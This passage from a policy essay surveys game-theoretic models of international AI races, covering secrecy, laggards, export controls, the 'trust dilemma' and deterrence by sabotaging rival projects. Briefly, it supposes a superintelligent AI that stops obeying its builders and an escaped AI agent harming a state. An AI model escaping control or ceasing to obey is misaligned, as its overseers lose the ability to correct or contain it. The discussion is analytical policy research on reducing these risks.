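| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. This effect dominates when capability matters much more than haste (a high µ). With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

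The finding about information complicates verification. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped training make restraint easier, but they may also reveal how close that rival is, which makes a race more dangerous if the agreement collapses. An agreement could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only whether a data centre has kept to the limits.

Enmity is easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. A state can also act alone to make losing less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should become more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. In the high-risk worked example, if better defences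 raised the value of losing from 10 to 40, a state would need to see only a 1/6 chance that its rival will hold back, down from 4/9, before holding back itself.

### Laggards, safety and secrets

The race in the 2013 model happens all at once, but in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, at an unpredictable pace. In each period they can wait until they understand it better, or deploy either a cautious version or a more powerful one that is more likely to win and to cause a disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses. A disaster gives both states −1, which is always worse than losing.

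A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a hostile state that is slightly behind can still win by cutting corners, so it takes the risk. The danger falls if it catches up. This complicates the case for export controls, which might make China cautious if they keep it far behind but reckless if they keep it only slightly behind. The model can't show whether a gap of six to nine months counts as small or large.

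Safety improvements can also increase the danger, because states may respond to a safer technology by using a more powerful version of it. In the worked example, two states that trust each other hold back when the risk is high, so there is no disaster. If researchers then reduce the risks to 5 and 10 per cent, both states race and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. This is a reason to agree on limits before relying on better safety methods, though Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements reduce the total danger once a technology is safe enough.

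Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) re-examine secrecy in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model a small lead may only slightly improve a state's chance of winning, whereas in the 2013 model the highest score always wins. When states learn one another's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically cut safety if they are close. States are usually safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each knows only its own, except when even a small lead is very likely to decide the race, as in the 2013 model.

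Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous depends partly on how much a few months' lead is worth, and experts disagree about that. States can also misjudge each other, and one that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. American physicists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, but Germany turned out to be far behind.

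A leader might persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing other technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the nuclear powers offered help with civil reactors. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because a side that cheats loses what the other side provides. When the prize for winning is large, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

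### The argument that racing defeats itself

The best-known case for racing comes from people who think that superintelligence would give its first owner complete military dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the likely effect of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that it would bring such dominance, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should oppose a race.

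If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence and might attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to understand the danger, didn't know about the project or expected to win. If China didn't understand the danger, there would be no race. A project that needs huge data centres would be hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Good security wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rival that couldn't steal the technology would have more reason to attack.

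A project that survived this stage might still lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it stopped obeying. It would probably have improved very fast, since rivals would otherwise have kept up, and fast improvement leaves less time to develop methods of control. Even an obedient system would give a few people overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

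Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by cooperating if the chance that the other will cooperate is above 1/9, so even poor verification would be enough.

#### Testing the premises

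The argument is persuasive against someone who wants military dominance. It is less persuasive against a government that wants economic growth, a stronger army or a larger market share, which are reasons Washington and Beijing give. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies use the same general-purpose models to write commercial software and to help develop their successors.

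Complete dominance may also be impossible. The political scientist James Fearon argues, in his contribution to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even against a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, states have less reason to race or to attack a state that does. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who cite Fearon in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), point out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

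Informed, rational states can also choose to race. Katzke and Futerman themselves imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that thought both outcomes equally bad would build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent. This is a more demanding test than their table of payoffs suggests, though inspections might meet it.

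Of the three dangers, the danger to democracy restrains governments the least. Citizens should fear a few people gaining that much power, but the leaders who decide whether to race might expect to be among those few.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the opposite case. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because falling behind would be worse still. In the worked example, this happens at high risk, where two racing states expect −7 each and neither would do better by stopping alone. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses won't work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game a pause can work if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

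Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that had fallen behind regularly went to war. This is some evidence for their first danger, but players in a war game risk nothing by attacking and may do so more readily than real leaders would.

Some researchers doubt that a race to AGI has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think the rhetoric overstates the facts, and a year later they wrote with Rendall that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence. In an assurance game, treating a cautious rival as a racer would be a serious mistake, because the rival would then have good reason to race.

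### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state would not bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which the nuclear powers avoided war because neither could survive one. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang is a technology executive. They deny recommending attacks. They say states already have the means and motive to threaten one another's projects, and they want to make the resulting standoff stable.

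*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default if governments reach no agreement. States could threaten each other's AI projects with anything from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. This would limit AI development, but there would be no agreed rules, and rival intelligence agencies would do the monitoring instead of inspectors.

Deterrence depends on a state knowing when its rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough, and on the rival knowing what would provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A state that waited for proof might act too late, while one that acted on suspicion might attack an ordinary commercial project. The problem grows as training needs fewer chips.

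Escalation is the other main worry. Katzke and Futerman think a state might launch a limited attack, wrongly believing that it could contain the war. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much risk of war a state would accept. Suppose that sabotage always stops the rival's project and leaves both sides with 10, unless it starts a war as bad as an AI disaster. When the risk from AI is low, a state whose rival is racing gets 39.5 by racing too, which is more than it gets from sabotage, so its threat of sabotage isn't believable. When the risk from AI is high, racing is worth −7, and sabotage is better if the chance of war is below about 15 per cent. The threat is therefore most credible when both sides greatly fear AI, which is also when an agreement would be easiest to keep.

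A state harmed by an escaped AI agent could also mistake it for sabotage, so states in such a standoff would need a working channel for discussing incidents even more than they do in the present rivalry.

### What the models leave out

Models with two states assume that each government decides how fast its country develops AI, but American companies also race one another. The 2013 model fits this better because its teams can be companies, but it gives every team the same level of enmity and includes no government that could restrain them. A state that promised other states it would slow down would first have to make its own companies slow down.

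**Gradual gains.** Most of the models have a single prize, won at a particular moment. So far, AI has improved step by step, and even companies behind the leaders earn money from each step. Abraham and colleagues include earnings along the way but acknowledge that second place might sometimes be better than first. Gradual gains make any one month less decisive, which favours restraint, but they also mean that whoever holds back gives up gains every year, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

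**Disagreement about risk.** In the simplest models, both sides hold the same beliefs about risk. If one government in the worked example believes the low risks and the other believes the high ones, the confident government will race whatever the other does. The worried one would prefer mutual restraint, but it will race too, because it expects −7 if both race and −23 if it holds back alone. One confident government is therefore enough to start a race. Shared evidence about danger could do more for cooperation than a promise, and a scientific panel or a common test might be valuable even if it had no power over anyone.

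**Domestic politics.** Roussel and colleagues observe that leaders also face strategic choices at home. An American president faces elections and may want the growth that AI brings now, while many of the benefits of restraint would come later or would consist of avoided disasters, which voters would not notice. A government may also be unable to make its successor keep a promise the successor dislikes. The other side has to estimate that risk too, and in an assurance game the risk may determine whether the chance of restraint is above or below 4/9.
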